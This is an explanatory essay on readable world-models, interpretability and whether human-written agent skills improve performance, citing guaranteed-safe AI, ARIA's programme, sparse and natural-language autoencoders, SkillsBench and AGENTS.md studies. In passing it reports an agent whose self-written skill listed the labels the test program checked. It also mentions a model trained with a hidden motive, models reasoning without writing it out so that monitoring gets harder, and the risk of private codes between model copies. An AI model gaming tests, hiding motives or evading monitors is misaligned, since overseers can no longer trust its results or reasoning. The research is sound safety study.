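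Other researchers want a readable world-model so that they can use it to prove that AI systems are safe. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose requiring developers of dangerous AI systems to provide a quantitative guarantee of safety. The guarantee has three components. A safety specification defines mathematically which effects are acceptable, a world-model describes how the system's outputs affect the world, and a verifier checks that the system meets the specification if the world-model is right.

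For an AI system that controls a drug pump, the specification might require that the concentration of the drug in the patient's blood almost never reaches a toxic level. The system outputs only a pumping rate, so without a world-model the verifier could check only a limit on that rate. A world-model of how the body absorbs and clears the drug connects the rate to the concentration. The system itself can remain an unreadable neural network, because the proof covers what it does. But people have to trust the world-model, so Dalrymple and colleagues say it should ideally be interpretable.

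They rank ways of building one by how much safety each would give if it worked:

| Level | World-model | Ways to build it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, with assumptions about the world left implicit in the training data | Ordinary training |
| 1 | A trained simulator that nobody can read | Learning from data |
| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, which people test against models from the scientific literature | Programs written by language models, or approximate Bayesian learning |
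| 3 | Causal models that human specialists have fully audited | Programs written by language models, with a full audit |
| 4 | Models that someone has proved consistent with the laws of physics | Writing by hand, derivation from physics, possibly programs written by language models |
| 5 | None, because the proof holds in every possible world | Writing by hand, in some cases |

Dalrymple and colleagues put hand-written models at Level 4 or 5 because people understand the assumptions of such models best. This seems generous, and Level 3 would be fairer, because one of their examples is epidemic simulators, which nobody has derived from physics. They also accept that people may be unable to write accurate enough models of human users, the economy or sensitive ecosystems. For those, they suggest having language models write probabilistic programs, which are ordinary code with chance events built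 in, so that specialists can read and correct them.

People are especially hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues propose listing a range of things a person might do, without saying how likely each is, and requiring the proof to hold for all of them. For example, a self-driving car might have to be safe whether a pedestrian stops, walks on or runs. The list stays readable, but if it is too long the car can never move, and if it is too short the proof doesn't cover what the pedestrian does.

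An obvious objection is that the world is too complex for any model to be accurate enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the guarantee can allow for the model's own unreliability. If the model goes wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, then a system proved safe in the model for n steps is safe in reality with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

Suppose a controller for a power grid acts once a minute, and its world-model is wrong at most once in 10,000 steps. The guarantee is then 87% for a day and only 36% for a week. To guarantee 99.9% for a week, the error rate would have to be about one in ten million. The formula makes the uncertainty explicit, but the guarantee is of little use unless the model is very accurate.

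They also argue that any AI system able to carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity would show that accurate world-models are possible. That is probably true, but such a model could be in the system's learned weights, where people couldn't audit it. Finally, they reply that every approach to safety depends on some beliefs about the world, and that a world-model at least makes them explicit. This is a good reason to write those beliefs down, but doing so doesn't make them more likely to be correct.

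### Safeguarded AI in practice

The UK government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is putting £59 million into this approach. Its Safeguarded AI programme began in 2024 with Dalrymple as director. The original plan was to show that AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so persuade the world to deploy powerful AI only with a "gatekeeper" that checked its outputs.

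Progress in AI led the programme to drop part of that plan, which was to fund a team to train AI models to use its tools. By late 2025 Dalrymple expected ordinary commercial models to be able to use the tools soon, and thought that probably no applicant would be worth selecting. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) describes how the agency cancelled the competition shortly before applications closed. Nora Ammann, who has taken over as director, writes in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, that the £18 million set aside for the competition went to the tools themselves. She also judges that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. Its page on ARIA's website, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, lists eight cybersecurity projects, with goals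 that range from containing AI agents to protecting the code on millions of Android devices. Dalrymple has stayed on as an adviser, and the programme is due to end in late 2027.

World-models are still central to the programme, but each one describes a particular system rather than everything. Researchers are designing languages in which people, and later AI systems, can write such a model, along with the system's safety specification and a proof that the system meets it. Ammann expects AI agents to do most of the writing and proving. People would concentrate on the specifications and assumptions, because a proof can't show that those are right. Software would help by pointing out edge cases and hidden assumptions.

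The agents' needs also affect how readable a world-model will be. Ammann wants the tools to store models and proofs as structured objects designed for machines instead of as text files. A person would therefore read a world-model through an interface and depend on that interface to show what matters.

Some of the work uses traditional methods. To model the supply of medicines, one team interviewed more than 80 people who work in that supply chain and built mathematical models of what they described. PUFF's engineers took a similar approach with their physiologist, but this team consulted many more experts.

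### A readable model that a machine learns

Thane Ruthenis, another safety researcher, wants a machine to learn a single large world-model. Ruthenis's 2025 *Research Agenda* aims for a model written in symbols and organised from the general to the particular, so that readers can navigate it. The model would have no goals of its own. If it contained enough science, people could use it to work out how to fully interpret neural networks, enhance human intelligence or align AI, and might never have to rely on a superintelligent agent for any of this.

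Earlier attempts to learn symbolic knowledge directly did badly, and Ruthenis thinks this was because it is hard to search through symbolic structures for the right one. The agenda therefore leaves open how the learning works and asks only that the output be symbolic. It relies on compression to make the output readable. The learner has to minimise

L(definitions) + L(data, given the definitions)

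where L is length, and the definitions are in a language people already read, such as Python. Suppose a definition of a cup takes 500 characters and shortens each of a thousand descriptions by 20. It saves 20,000 characters for 500, so the learner keeps it. Ruthenis expects the shortest description of a large and varied set of data to contain many such definitions, built on top of one another, with each piece of information stored once.

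This relies on the idea of natural abstractions, which the researcher John Wentworth developed. His example is daytime. Light readings taken all over a town rise and fall together, and "daytime" names the information they share. If the world has many regularities like this, a good learner should find them, and people should already have words for many of them.

The weak point in the argument is the inference that a short program will be readable. Ruthenis argues that the learner wouldn't fall back on a neural network, because writing out every weight would take a lot of space. But a network with eight billion weights takes up only about 16 gigabytes. If it shortened 800 gigabytes of text to 80, it would save far more space than it used. The learner would reject it only if some readable program did even better, and whether such a program exists is in dispute. Very short programs are also often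 hard to read, which Ruthenis acknowledges and hopes to fix with practical adjustments.

Ruthenis argues that a readable model is possible, and the main evidence is that people understand their own world-models by breaking complicated things into parts simple enough to hold in mind. PUFF's physiologist is a counterexample, because he couldn't simply state the rules he used. Ruthenis concedes in a footnote that people may be able to reach some of what they know only through intuition, but considers the rest symbolic enough.

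The agenda is at an early stage. It divides the work into three problems:

- The learner must find the abstraction behind a given set of measurements. Ruthenis considers the theory well developed.
- It must recognise a known abstraction when it turns up in a new place, as when the front page of a newspaper describes different events each day. Ruthenis has a concept for this but no formal version.
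- It must sort raw data into sets that illustrate the same abstraction. Ruthenis has only preliminary ideas about this.

The problems are also circular, since a learner needs sorted data to find abstractions and needs abstractions to sort the data. Ruthenis optimistically expects the work to take three to five years and has offered readers $5 to $100 for finding a flaw that changes the plan.

### Designing the algorithms by hand

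In the short proposal *Goal*, Johannes Mayer argues that people should understand the algorithms that build a world-model as well as the world-model itself. Researchers would design these algorithms of intelligence directly instead of letting them emerge in a neural network during training, as developers do today. The algorithms would stay fixed, and only the world-model would change. Researchers could then reason about the system and give it one narrow but decisive task, such as uploading a human mind to a computer.

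Byrnes replied that it is impractical for programmers to write in facts like "tires are black", and that if the system instead learns such facts from unlabelled data, the programmers end up with a giant structure full of entries like "ENTITY 92852384 implies ENTITY 8593483 with probability 0.36". The system's goals would then refer to entries nobody could interpret.

Mayer accepted that the world-model would be learned, but argued that it would still improve on neural networks because people would at least know what kind of structure they were looking at. They could also make the learner produce clearer models, much as C programmers write clearer code by avoiding "goto", which jumps to another part of the program. If they knew how the system stored concepts, they might work out the minimum it needed to know for a task and withhold everything else, including human psychology.

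Byrnes was unconvinced. He compared an image classifier with 100 million weights to one with five million lines of Python and a million meaningless variable names. The Python is a little less obscure but still unreadable. He also pointed out that people already understand the algorithms that train and run today's neural networks, but can't read the content that training produces. Mayer's plan would leave that problem largely in place. Byrnes also doubted that withholding psychology would work, because an algorithm that can learn about cars by watching a street can learn about people in the same way.

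This seems right about readable knowledge, but Mayer's better argument is about control. Someone who understands a search procedure can limit how many steps ahead it plans, and will understand the effect better than if they had cut a network's computing power. But Byrnes notes that nobody knows how many steps a dangerous plan takes, and it might take fewer than the intended one. He also worries that success would produce an AGI cheap enough for many people to run. Mayer's answer was to keep the code secret.

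### Could a language model write it for less?

Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, argued that buying Cyc would be a poor use of money. Cycorp's revenue was about $5 million a year, according to a search result that Byrnes hadn't checked, and Gwern guessed that the company would cost five times that. Gwern thought that most of Cyc's knowledge base was useless or quickly losing value, and that the same $25 million could extract a great deal of knowledge from existing language models. Gwern cited West and colleagues, who had already used GPT-3 to write millions of commonsense statements.

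Byrnes would accept readable knowledge from any source, but doubted that a machine could label it. A knowledge base needs hundreds of thousands of unambiguous terms, such as one for "friend" in the Quaker sense, and he had assumed people would have to write them all. Gwern replied that failing to get something out of a model doesn't show the model lacks it.

Gwern was largely right on this point. A current language model can easily create and define separate terms for a Quaker and a close companion, but using them consistently across a million entries is harder. If some entries use the Quaker term for members of the Religious Society of Friends and others use it for anybody's friend who is a Quaker, researchers who test a link against those entries will get contradictory results. Reviewers could look for such confusions by comparing samples of entries for the same term.

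But a language model that writes a labelled knowledge base doesn't label its own weights or another system's, so researchers would still have to match the entries to the weights. The knowledge base would also be a less independent check. If the model being inspected is similar to the one that wrote the facts, both may have learned the same mistake in training, and the test would miss it. People checked Cyc's assertions by hand, so Cyc is less likely to share a language model's mistakes. It might therefore still be worth having as a second reference, though perhaps not at $25 million. One commenter on Byrnes's proposal suggested training a model on the small parts of Cyc that are already public, as a cheap way to estimate what the whole would be worth.

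### Concepts that people have no words for

A readable world-model can only label concepts that somebody has put into it. Byrnes expects AGIs to develop ideas that people could understand only after years of study, or not at all. Even a perfect match between Cyc and such a system would leave those ideas unlabeled, and the system's most important plans could depend on them.

Wentworth thinks most unfamiliar concepts will be learnable. Someone who grew up in a desert may have no concept of snow, but will understand it soon after seeing some. Ruthenis similarly argues that if the learner needs an unfamiliar language to describe the world compactly, it must first define that language in Python, and the most compact definition should be a chain of simple steps. A reader could start from familiar terms and follow the steps from there. Ruthenis compares the effort to understanding a vast codebase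 while learning new physics from a textbook.

An operator who has to decide today whether to approve an AGI's plan can't wait that long. Understanding a new concept may also not be enough. Byrnes gives the example of a person who hears for the first time that a human mind can be copied digitally. The person can grasp the idea in a minute and still not know whether the copy's welfare matters, which someone would have to settle before using the concept in a safety specification.

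Dalrymple and colleagues suggest keeping unfamiliar concepts out of a world-model learned from data as far as possible. Developers could make the machine favour theories that it can translate into ordinary language and back with little error. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that, at least for models of human behaviour, the theory people can read may not be the one that predicts best.

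## The case for learning everything and interpreting it afterwards

Many AI researchers would choose the theory that predicts best over one that people can read. They think a system should learn what it needs in whatever form makes learning easiest, and that people should work out afterwards what it has learned.

### The Bitter Lesson

Richard Sutton helped to found reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. He also wrote the best-known argument against building human knowledge into AI systems. Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, relies on four cases:

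- In chess, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 by searching through enormous numbers of possible moves. Most computer chess researchers had been trying to use human understanding of the game. They complained that brute force was not a general strategy and that people don't play chess that way.
- In Go, researchers put great effort into using human knowledge to avoid search. Success came about 20 years later than in chess, from programs that combined search with self-play, in which a program plays against itself and learns to judge who is winning.
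- In speech recognition, DARPA, a US military research agency, sponsored a competition in the 1970s. Programs that used knowledge of words, speech sounds and the vocal tract lost to statistical programs that did much more computation. Deep learning later did better still with even less human knowledge.
- In computer vision, early programs looked for edges, simple solid shapes or other features that researchers had chosen. Modern networks learn their own features and perform much better.

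Sutton says that building in human knowledge always helps in the short run, but that the gains level off and the built-in knowledge eventually holds back progress. He says the breakthrough then comes from search and learning, which keep improving as computing power grows.

Sutton thinks researchers keep repeating the mistake because they plan as if computing power were fixed. If the price of computing halves every two years, it falls by a factor of less than three during a three-year project, so adding human knowledge looks like the best way to improve a program. Over 20 years, the price falls by a factor of about a thousand. He thinks knowledge and computation usually compete, though they could in principle work together, because researchers who spend their time on one have less for the other, they get attached to their approach, and built-in knowledge complicates a program in ways that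 make extra computing power harder to use.

Sutton also thinks that the contents of minds, such as ideas about space, objects and other agents, are endlessly complex, and that people should therefore build in only the methods for discovering them. He doesn't mention Cyc, but its long dependence on hand-coding closely fits the pattern he describes.

### What people still have to supply

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton a week later in *A Better Lesson*, objecting that human ingenuity has only moved to other parts of these systems. Sutton's own vision example includes some of it. Sutton notes that modern vision networks keep convolution, which applies the same small detector at every position in a picture. Engineers chose this design because they knew that a cat looks much the same in the left corner as in the right. Deep Blue also judged chess positions by about 8,000 features,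 many of which its engineers had tuned by hand.

This corrects the history but doesn't weaken the argument much. Convolution encodes one very general fact about pictures, which is much less specific than a list of facts about cats. Since 2020 researchers have also built vision networks without convolution, and these do as well or better when they have enough training data, much as Sutton would expect.

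Sutton's lesson is weaker where the knowledge isn't available to learn. In all four of his cases, the rules were fixed or examples were plentiful. A system with no records from a particular kitchen or hospital can't work out the rules there, however much computing power it has.

Sutton's lesson is also about decades of research. A firm that needs a working system next year can sensibly build in human knowledge, which he says always helps in the short term, though how much it still helps today's agents has to be tested.

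### Experience in place of human data

Sutton's 2019 essay gives no reason to object to language models, which learn by a general method that improves with computing power. But they learn largely from text people wrote, and Sutton now sees this as a limit too. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) predict that new agents will become superhuman by learning mostly from experience, that is, by acting and learning from the results. This argument is much broader than the one against hand-written rules, because it covers everything AI systems learn from people, including web text, expert examples and ratings of a model's answers.

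The reasoning is that a system trained to imitate people can learn only what people already know. In 2017, for example, a team led by David Silver built AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that started with only the rules and learned by playing itself. It won 100 games to 0 against the program that had learned partly from human games and had beaten the champion Lee Sedol the year before. The team also trained a similar network on experts' games alone. That network was better at predicting experts' moves, but the self-taught network played better within a day of training.

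The obvious reply is that language models have done extremely well on human data. Silver and Sutton themselves credit them with "a sweeping level of generality". Human text also gives a system a starting point for learning from experience. Suppose a proof takes 20 steps, and only one of ten options works at each step. A program that guesses at random will find the proof about once in 10²⁰ attempts. If training on human proofs raises its chance of a correct step to 80%, it will succeed about once in 87 attempts, and it can then learn from its successes. Developers can therefore use both human data and experience, and they now commonly train a model on text first and then have it practise.

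Practice also needs a reliable way to tell success from failure. A game of Go has a winner and Lean can check a proof, but no comparable test can score how a nurse handles a frightened patient, and no hospital would let an agent learn doses by trying them out. Silver and Sutton are probably right that human data holds systems back where software can easily check the results, but their case is much weaker where mistakes can do serious harm or success is a matter of judgment.

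Learning from experience would probably also make systems harder to read. Training on human text pushes a model to form concepts that people have words for. That pressure is weaker when a model learns from its own actions, so more of its concepts could be the unnamed kind that worries Byrnes.

### Is readability worth a loss of ability?

Sutton's essay doesn't discuss whether people should be able to read what a system has learned. But if the contents of minds are endlessly complex, a system restricted to readable knowledge will presumably be less capable, so a developer with competitors would have a reason to drop the restriction.

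One reply is that a readable system can be worth some loss of ability. Suppose an unreadable system is wrong in 3% of cases and nobody can spot its mistakes in time. A readable system is wrong in 5% of cases, but staff catch half of its mistakes, so its mistakes do harm in only 2.5% of cases. The readable system is safer even though it is less accurate. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) makes a related point about AI agents in settings such as critical infrastructure. It explains that an agent can do more harm by acting wrongly when it has more access and more is at stake, so people need to be able to see what it is doing and step in. This reply depends on staff catching mistakes and on the loss of ability being small.

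There may also not be much of a trade-off. Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, studied the image-recognition network InceptionV1. Researchers had found almost no neurons they could interpret in its last layer. Cammarata reports in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) that 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer become easy to interpret after ordinary design improvements, which engineers originally developed to help deep layers learn. The network's size and training data stayed the same. Cammarata found the same result in networks whose sizes differed by a factor of 300.

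If this is right in general, training networks to be more capable can make them more readable as a side effect. But Cammarata calls it a working hypothesis, and the clearest evidence comes from an image network that is tiny by today's standards. In concept bottleneck models, people name the concepts in advance, so readability isn't left to chance.

### Splitting a network's activity into features

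People who let a system learn in an unreadable form usually still want to know what it has learned. Most of their tools examine activations, the numbers that a network's layers produce as it processes a text. Activations change with every word, unlike the network's weights, which stay the same from one text to the next.

Activations at first looked too tangled to interpret. For example, one neuron in an image network responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, in which a network with more concepts than neurons spreads each concept over several neurons and uses each neuron for several concepts.

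A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that tries to undo this. It learns a long list of directions, d₁ to dₙ, and rebuilds each set of activations x as a weighted sum of a few of them:

x̂ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Training adjusts the directions and the strengths f, which can't be negative, to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

The first part measures how far the sum is from the real activations. The second part penalises using many features, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

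Suppose a layer has two neurons, and the list has directions for "cup" (1, 0), "rain" (0, 1) and "music" (0.6, 0.8). The activations (0.6, 0.8) could be 0.6 of cup plus 0.8 of rain, or 1 of music. Both match exactly, but cup and rain have a total strength of 1.4 and music has a strength of 1, so the penalty is lower for music. Music is a sensible guess if few concepts are active at once, but it would be wrong for a passage about drinking a cup of tea in the rain.

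The features come without names. To label one, a person or a language model reads the passages that activate it most and writes a description of what they have in common. An autoencoder can have millions of features, too many for people to label by hand. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* describes software that uses language models to write and score the labels. *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of Anthropic's tests on its model Claude Mythos Preview, lists labels such as "security bypass" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing".

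These autoencoders leave a lot out. Bushnaq (2024) estimated in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that when researchers replace one layer's activations with an autoencoder's reconstruction of them, the model usually predicts text only as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Autoencoders may have improved since then, but the estimate shows how much a list of sensible-looking features can miss.

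Disappointments like this changed the field's priorities. Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind gave up trying to reverse-engineer whole networks and now favours problems where it can measure progress. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) cites work at Anthropic in which a simple method of adjusting a model's activations worked better than complex ones.

Cammarata thinks most neurons that seem to have several unrelated jobs don't, and that researchers can study neurons directly, without an autoencoder. A neuron's jobs may seem unrelated because one grew out of another. For example, one neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", then grew to detect "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, Cammarata estimated that about 90% of neurons have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and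 2 to 4% remain unexplained. In a network with a million neurons, that would still leave 20,000 to 40,000 unexplained.

Tigges and colleagues add that few neurons matter at any moment. When they silenced the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in a related model, its loss, a measure of prediction error, rose by only 2.9%. Neurons can detect harmful text without labels, but Shone and Dunlap found that they usually do so less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, praises the Goodfire research but points out that nobody knows whether it applies to companies' models with unpublished designs. One purpose of interpretability is also to anticipate behaviour in unfamiliar situations, where a description that fits a neuron on ordinary text may fail.

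### Translating activity into text

Anthropic has developed a method that produces sentences instead of a list of features. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with a model they want to understand and make two more copies of it:

1. They run text through the original model and record its activations h at one layer.
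2. One copy, the verbaliser, takes h and writes a short explanation z.
3. The other copy, the reconstructor, sees only z and tries to work out h. Its answer is ĥ.
4. Training rewards the verbaliser for explanations that make ‖h − ĥ‖² small, and also improves the reconstructor.

Nobody has to know in advance what the activations mean, because an explanation counts as useful if the reconstructor can recover the activations from it. The finished systems account for 60 to 80% of the variation in the activations.

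The score doesn't depend on whether the explanations are true or even readable, so the two copies could in principle develop a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues prevent this by first training both copies on ordinary summaries of text and then penalising the verbaliser for drifting too far from its starting point. They also test the explanations by editing them. When Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", the explanation suggested that the model planned to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed the explanation to mention a mouse, converted the edit back into activations and added the difference to the model's own activations. About half the time, the new line no longer ended with "rabbit", and the most common replacements were "mouse" and "house". The explanation therefore reflected something that affected the output, although editing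 it was far less reliable than editing a rule in PUFF.

The method has already helped researchers find faulty training data. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. Explanations showed that the model kept representing the user as a native Russian speaker, which led researchers to training examples that paired translated questions with untranslated answers.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) also describes a test in which an AI auditor had to discover a hidden motive that researchers had trained into a model. With the explanations but no access to the training data, the auditor succeeded 12 to 15% of the time, compared with less than 3% with other interpretability tools. That is a large improvement, but the auditor still failed in most attempts.

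The explanations can also be wrong. One included the false claim that a text contained the phrase "Wearing my white jacket". Anyone can catch that mistake by reading the text, but a claim about a model's unspoken reasoning is harder to check. So interpreting a network afterwards in effect brings back the job of vetting, which Anthropic's researchers do by looking for recurring themes and trying to confirm them by other methods.

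Computation also limits how much the verbaliser can explain, because it writes hundreds of word-fragments for each set of activations it reads. At 300 per set, explaining every position in a transcript of 10,000 word-fragments would require writing three million.

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, is a tool that needs less computation. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) use it in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* to find concepts a model is ready to put into words. A Jacobian is a table that shows how much each output number changes when each input number changes slightly. The lens averages these tables over many positions in text to produce one fixed calculation per layer. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) present an improved version that groups similar activations and mostly discards the groups that give poor readings. This version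 reveals the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably.

### The position in December 2026

Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim for a full account of how neural networks work. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that this has proved difficult and that the team now focuses on work likely to improve safety within 18 months. Translating internal activity into text is proving feasible, and Anthropic already runs monitors based on these tools in production.

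Developers increasingly need such monitors because models' written reasoning is becoming a less complete guide to what they do. Lindsey notes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. But the team doesn't yet consider its tools reliable enough to be a primary safeguard, so developers still need others that work when nobody can tell what a model has learned.

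## Does human-supplied knowledge still improve performance?

Sutton's Bitter Lesson predicts that built-in human knowledge helps at first and then matters less as systems learn more. Agent skills make this easy to test, because researchers can give an agent the same task with and without a skill. Several teams did this in 2026, and some also let the agent write or revise the skill.

### The same agents with and without curated skills

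*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contains 87 tasks of the kind specialists do for a living, such as picking out flood-prone river stations from water records, comparing hedge funds' regulatory filings, and repairing software that no longer builds. The contributors estimated that a typical specialist working without AI would need at least an hour for 81 of the tasks, and more than four hours for 28 of those. Each task comes with one or more curated skills, which must apply to a whole class of problems and must not contain the answer to the task.

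The researchers tested 18 configurations, each pairing a language model with a harness, the software that gives the model access to files, tools and skills. Each configuration attempted every task three times without the skills and three times with them, for a total of 9,396 runs. A test program checked whether each run passed.

The average pass rate was 33.9% without skills and 50.5% with them, a gain of 16.6 percentage points. Every configuration improved, though the gains ranged from 4.1 points to 25.7. A gain of 10 points means more for an agent that starts at 80% than for one that starts at 20%, so Li and colleagues also calculated how much of the possible improvement the skills delivered:

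g = (pass rate with skills − pass rate without) / (100 − pass rate without)

OpenAI's GPT-5.5, in the OpenHands harness, went from 51.5% to 67.3%. It gained 15.8 of a possible 48.5 percentage points, so g was about 33%. The average over all configurations was 25.5%.

This is good evidence that skills can help a great deal, but it probably overstates how much a typical skill helps with a typical task. Reviewers accepted only 87 of 400 submitted tasks, and one reason for rejection was that skills made no measurable difference. The skills were also unusually good, averaging 10.1 out of 12 on the researchers' quality scale, compared with 6.2 for publicly available skills.

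Even these skills lowered the pass rate on 13 of the 87 tasks, by up to 7.4 points. When Li and colleagues read the records of such runs, they found skills that prescribed an elaborate procedure where a simple one would have worked, replaced a better approach the agent would otherwise have taken, or sent the agent to a tool it couldn't debug. Tasks with short or medium-length skills gained about 20 points, while the five tasks with the longest skills gained only 0.7.

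### Which fields gain most

The gains varied a lot between fields:

| Field | Gain in points | Pass rate without skills | Pass rate with curated skills | Number of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural science | 28.8 | 42.0% | 70.8% | 14 |
| Media and content production | 24.1 | 23.3% | 47.4% | 5 |
| Cybersecurity | 18.9 | 29.5% | 48.4% | 7 |
| Industrial and physical systems | 15.7 | 23.9% | 39.6% | 14 |
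| Finance and economics | 14.2 | 19.1% | 33.3% | 9 |
| Office work | 12.6 | 40.5% | 53.0% | 14 |
| Software engineering | 11.6 | 37.6% | 49.2% | 16 |
| Mathematics and operations research | 9.7 | 45.7% | 55.4% | 8 |

Li and colleagues think gains differ between fields because of what models have seen in training. The internet is full of code and worked mathematics, but it has far less about how a hydrologist or an intrusion analyst works. This is plausible, although with only five tasks in media and seven in cybersecurity, the exact order of the fields means little. Difficulty alone doesn't explain the pattern. Finance had the lowest pass rate without skills but gained only half as much as natural science, which started with one of the highest.

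On the flood task, agents without the skill invented their own thresholds or fitted the wrong statistical distribution, and passed 1.9% of the time. The skill specified the log-Pearson type III distribution, which is the US Geological Survey's standard for estimating how often a river will flood, and showed which functions to call. With it, the pass rate rose to 68.5%. The models' training data probably covered this distribution, so the skill may have helped mainly by identifying it as the one to use. An agent is unlikely to look for such advice if its own method seems to be working.

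Other skills supplied plain facts. No agent could compare the hedge funds' filings without help, because the agents failed to find the right documents or misread the tables. A skill that explained where the US regulator keeps the filings and how it lays them out raised the pass rate from zero to 68.5%.

### Who wrote the curated skills?

People selected or wrote the skills in SkillsBench, but they may have used AI to write them. Contributors took skills from public repositories or drew on their own experience. Li and colleagues required people to write the task instructions and ran those through a detector of AI-generated text, but they describe no such check for the skills. Public sources held about two million skills by then, and people added more than 33,000 on one day in April 2026, so AI probably helped write some of them.

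Some curated skills may therefore be AI drafts that a person chose, tested or corrected. If so, the 16.6 points measure the combined value of people's writing, selection and checking. They would still be evidence that human knowledge helps, since telling a good draft from a bad one requires knowing the field, but they wouldn't show that experts must write skills from scratch.

The fit between skills and tasks is a bigger concern. Contributors submitted each task with its skills, so they knew which problem the skills had to solve. An automated check rejected skills that contained a task's file names, constants or expected outputs. But when Li and colleagues examined the ten tasks with the largest gains, they found skills that specified the exact file format or a property of the answer that the test program checked. A nurse who writes a skill for a hospital's agent can't know next month's cases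 that precisely.

### Skills that agents write for themselves

Li and colleagues also had agents write their own skills. One session of the agent read the task and wrote one or more skills for tasks of that type, using Anthropic's official skill for writing skills, with orders not to solve the task. A fresh session then attempted the task with only those skills. The researchers tried this with three configurations:

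| Agent and model | No skills | Self-written skills | Curated skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

Curated skills raised the pass rate by 18.2 to 24.8 points, while self-written skills lowered it by 8.1 to 11.5. A few runs with self-written skills were missing, but counting them all as passes would shrink the losses by only one to three points.

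To find out why the self-written skills did so badly, the researchers read the records of a few runs, most chosen because the results differed sharply between conditions. Some of the skills were wrong. In one task the agent had to work out the mass of a scanned object. In its own skill, it had written as a "critical gotcha" that the coordinates were in millimetres, and had included a script to convert them. The agent ran the script without question and reported a mass that was wrong by a factor of a thousand. The curated skill included a warning against this assumption. However, the test program was patched ten days later to accept answers based on millimetres as well, so the agent's reading of the task can't have been absurd.

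Other failures had little to do with the content of the skills. Claude Code wrote its skill and attempted the task in the same trial, and in one case it used up the run writing the skill before it had produced an answer. In 10 of 12 runs with Codex and Gemini CLI, the agents never opened or mentioned their skills.

This last finding makes the result harder to interpret. An agent that never opens a skill should have about the same pass rate as it would without one, but Codex's pass rate fell by 11.3 points. Either the agents opened their skills more often in the unaudited runs, or something else in the set-up lowered the scores. The experiment shows that this way of producing skills worked badly, but it is weaker evidence that the models had nothing useful to write down.

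The clearest success of a self-written skill was misleading, because the skill would be nearly useless for any page other than the one in the test. For a task about web pages whose parts jump around while loading, Claude Code wrote a skill that listed the test page's faulty components and every label the test program would check. Claude Code passed every time with this skill and failed every time with the curated one.

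### Instructions for a code repository

A different kind of human instruction has done much less well. More than 60,000 public software projects contain a context file, usually called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, with information for coding agents on how the code is organised, which tools to use and how to run the tests. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these files help agents fix bugs and add features.

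The researchers collected 138 tasks from 12 lesser-known Python projects whose developers had supplied a context file. Four coding agents attempted each task without a file, with the developers' file, and with a file the agent had generated as its maker recommends. An AI-text detector rated the developers' files as significantly less likely to be machine-written, so the contrast between human and machine authorship is clearer here than in SkillsBench.

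The developers' files raised the average success rate from 59.6% to 62.0%, but a gain of this size could easily be chance (p = 0.21; if the files had no effect, a difference at least this large would appear about one time in five). The machine-written files lowered the rate by about two points, which could also be chance. The gap of about four points between the two kinds of file is statistically significant, so the developers' files did better than the machine-written ones, but neither kind was clearly better than no file. On another 300 tasks, from popular projects that had no developers' files, machine-written files made almost no difference.

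Machine-written context files made a task 20% more expensive on average in the popular projects and 23% more expensive in the lesser-known ones. The developers' files added about 19%, averaged over the four agents. The extra money went on following the instructions, as agents ran more tests, searched and read more files, and used the tools that the context files recommended. They used a package manager called uv 1.6 times per task when the context file mentioned it, and almost never otherwise. Most context files included an overview of the code, but this didn't help agents reach the relevant files sooner.

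Gloaguen and colleagues suspected that the machine-written context files mostly repeated the projects' other documentation. To test this, they deleted that documentation, including all text guides and example code, and tested three of the agents without it. The machine-written files then raised the success rate by 2.7 points on average and did better than the developers' files. Who wrote the file therefore seems to matter less than whether it contains anything the agent couldn't easily find elsewhere.

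Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, looked at why context files rarely turn a failure into a success. In 288 runs, two agents attempted up to 17 tasks from three projects with no context, with the whole file always in view, or with reference pages they could look up. Claude passed 53.3% of its runs with no context and 55.6% with either the whole file or the reference pages. Codex passed 58.8% with no context, 56.9% with the whole file and 52.9% with the reference pages.

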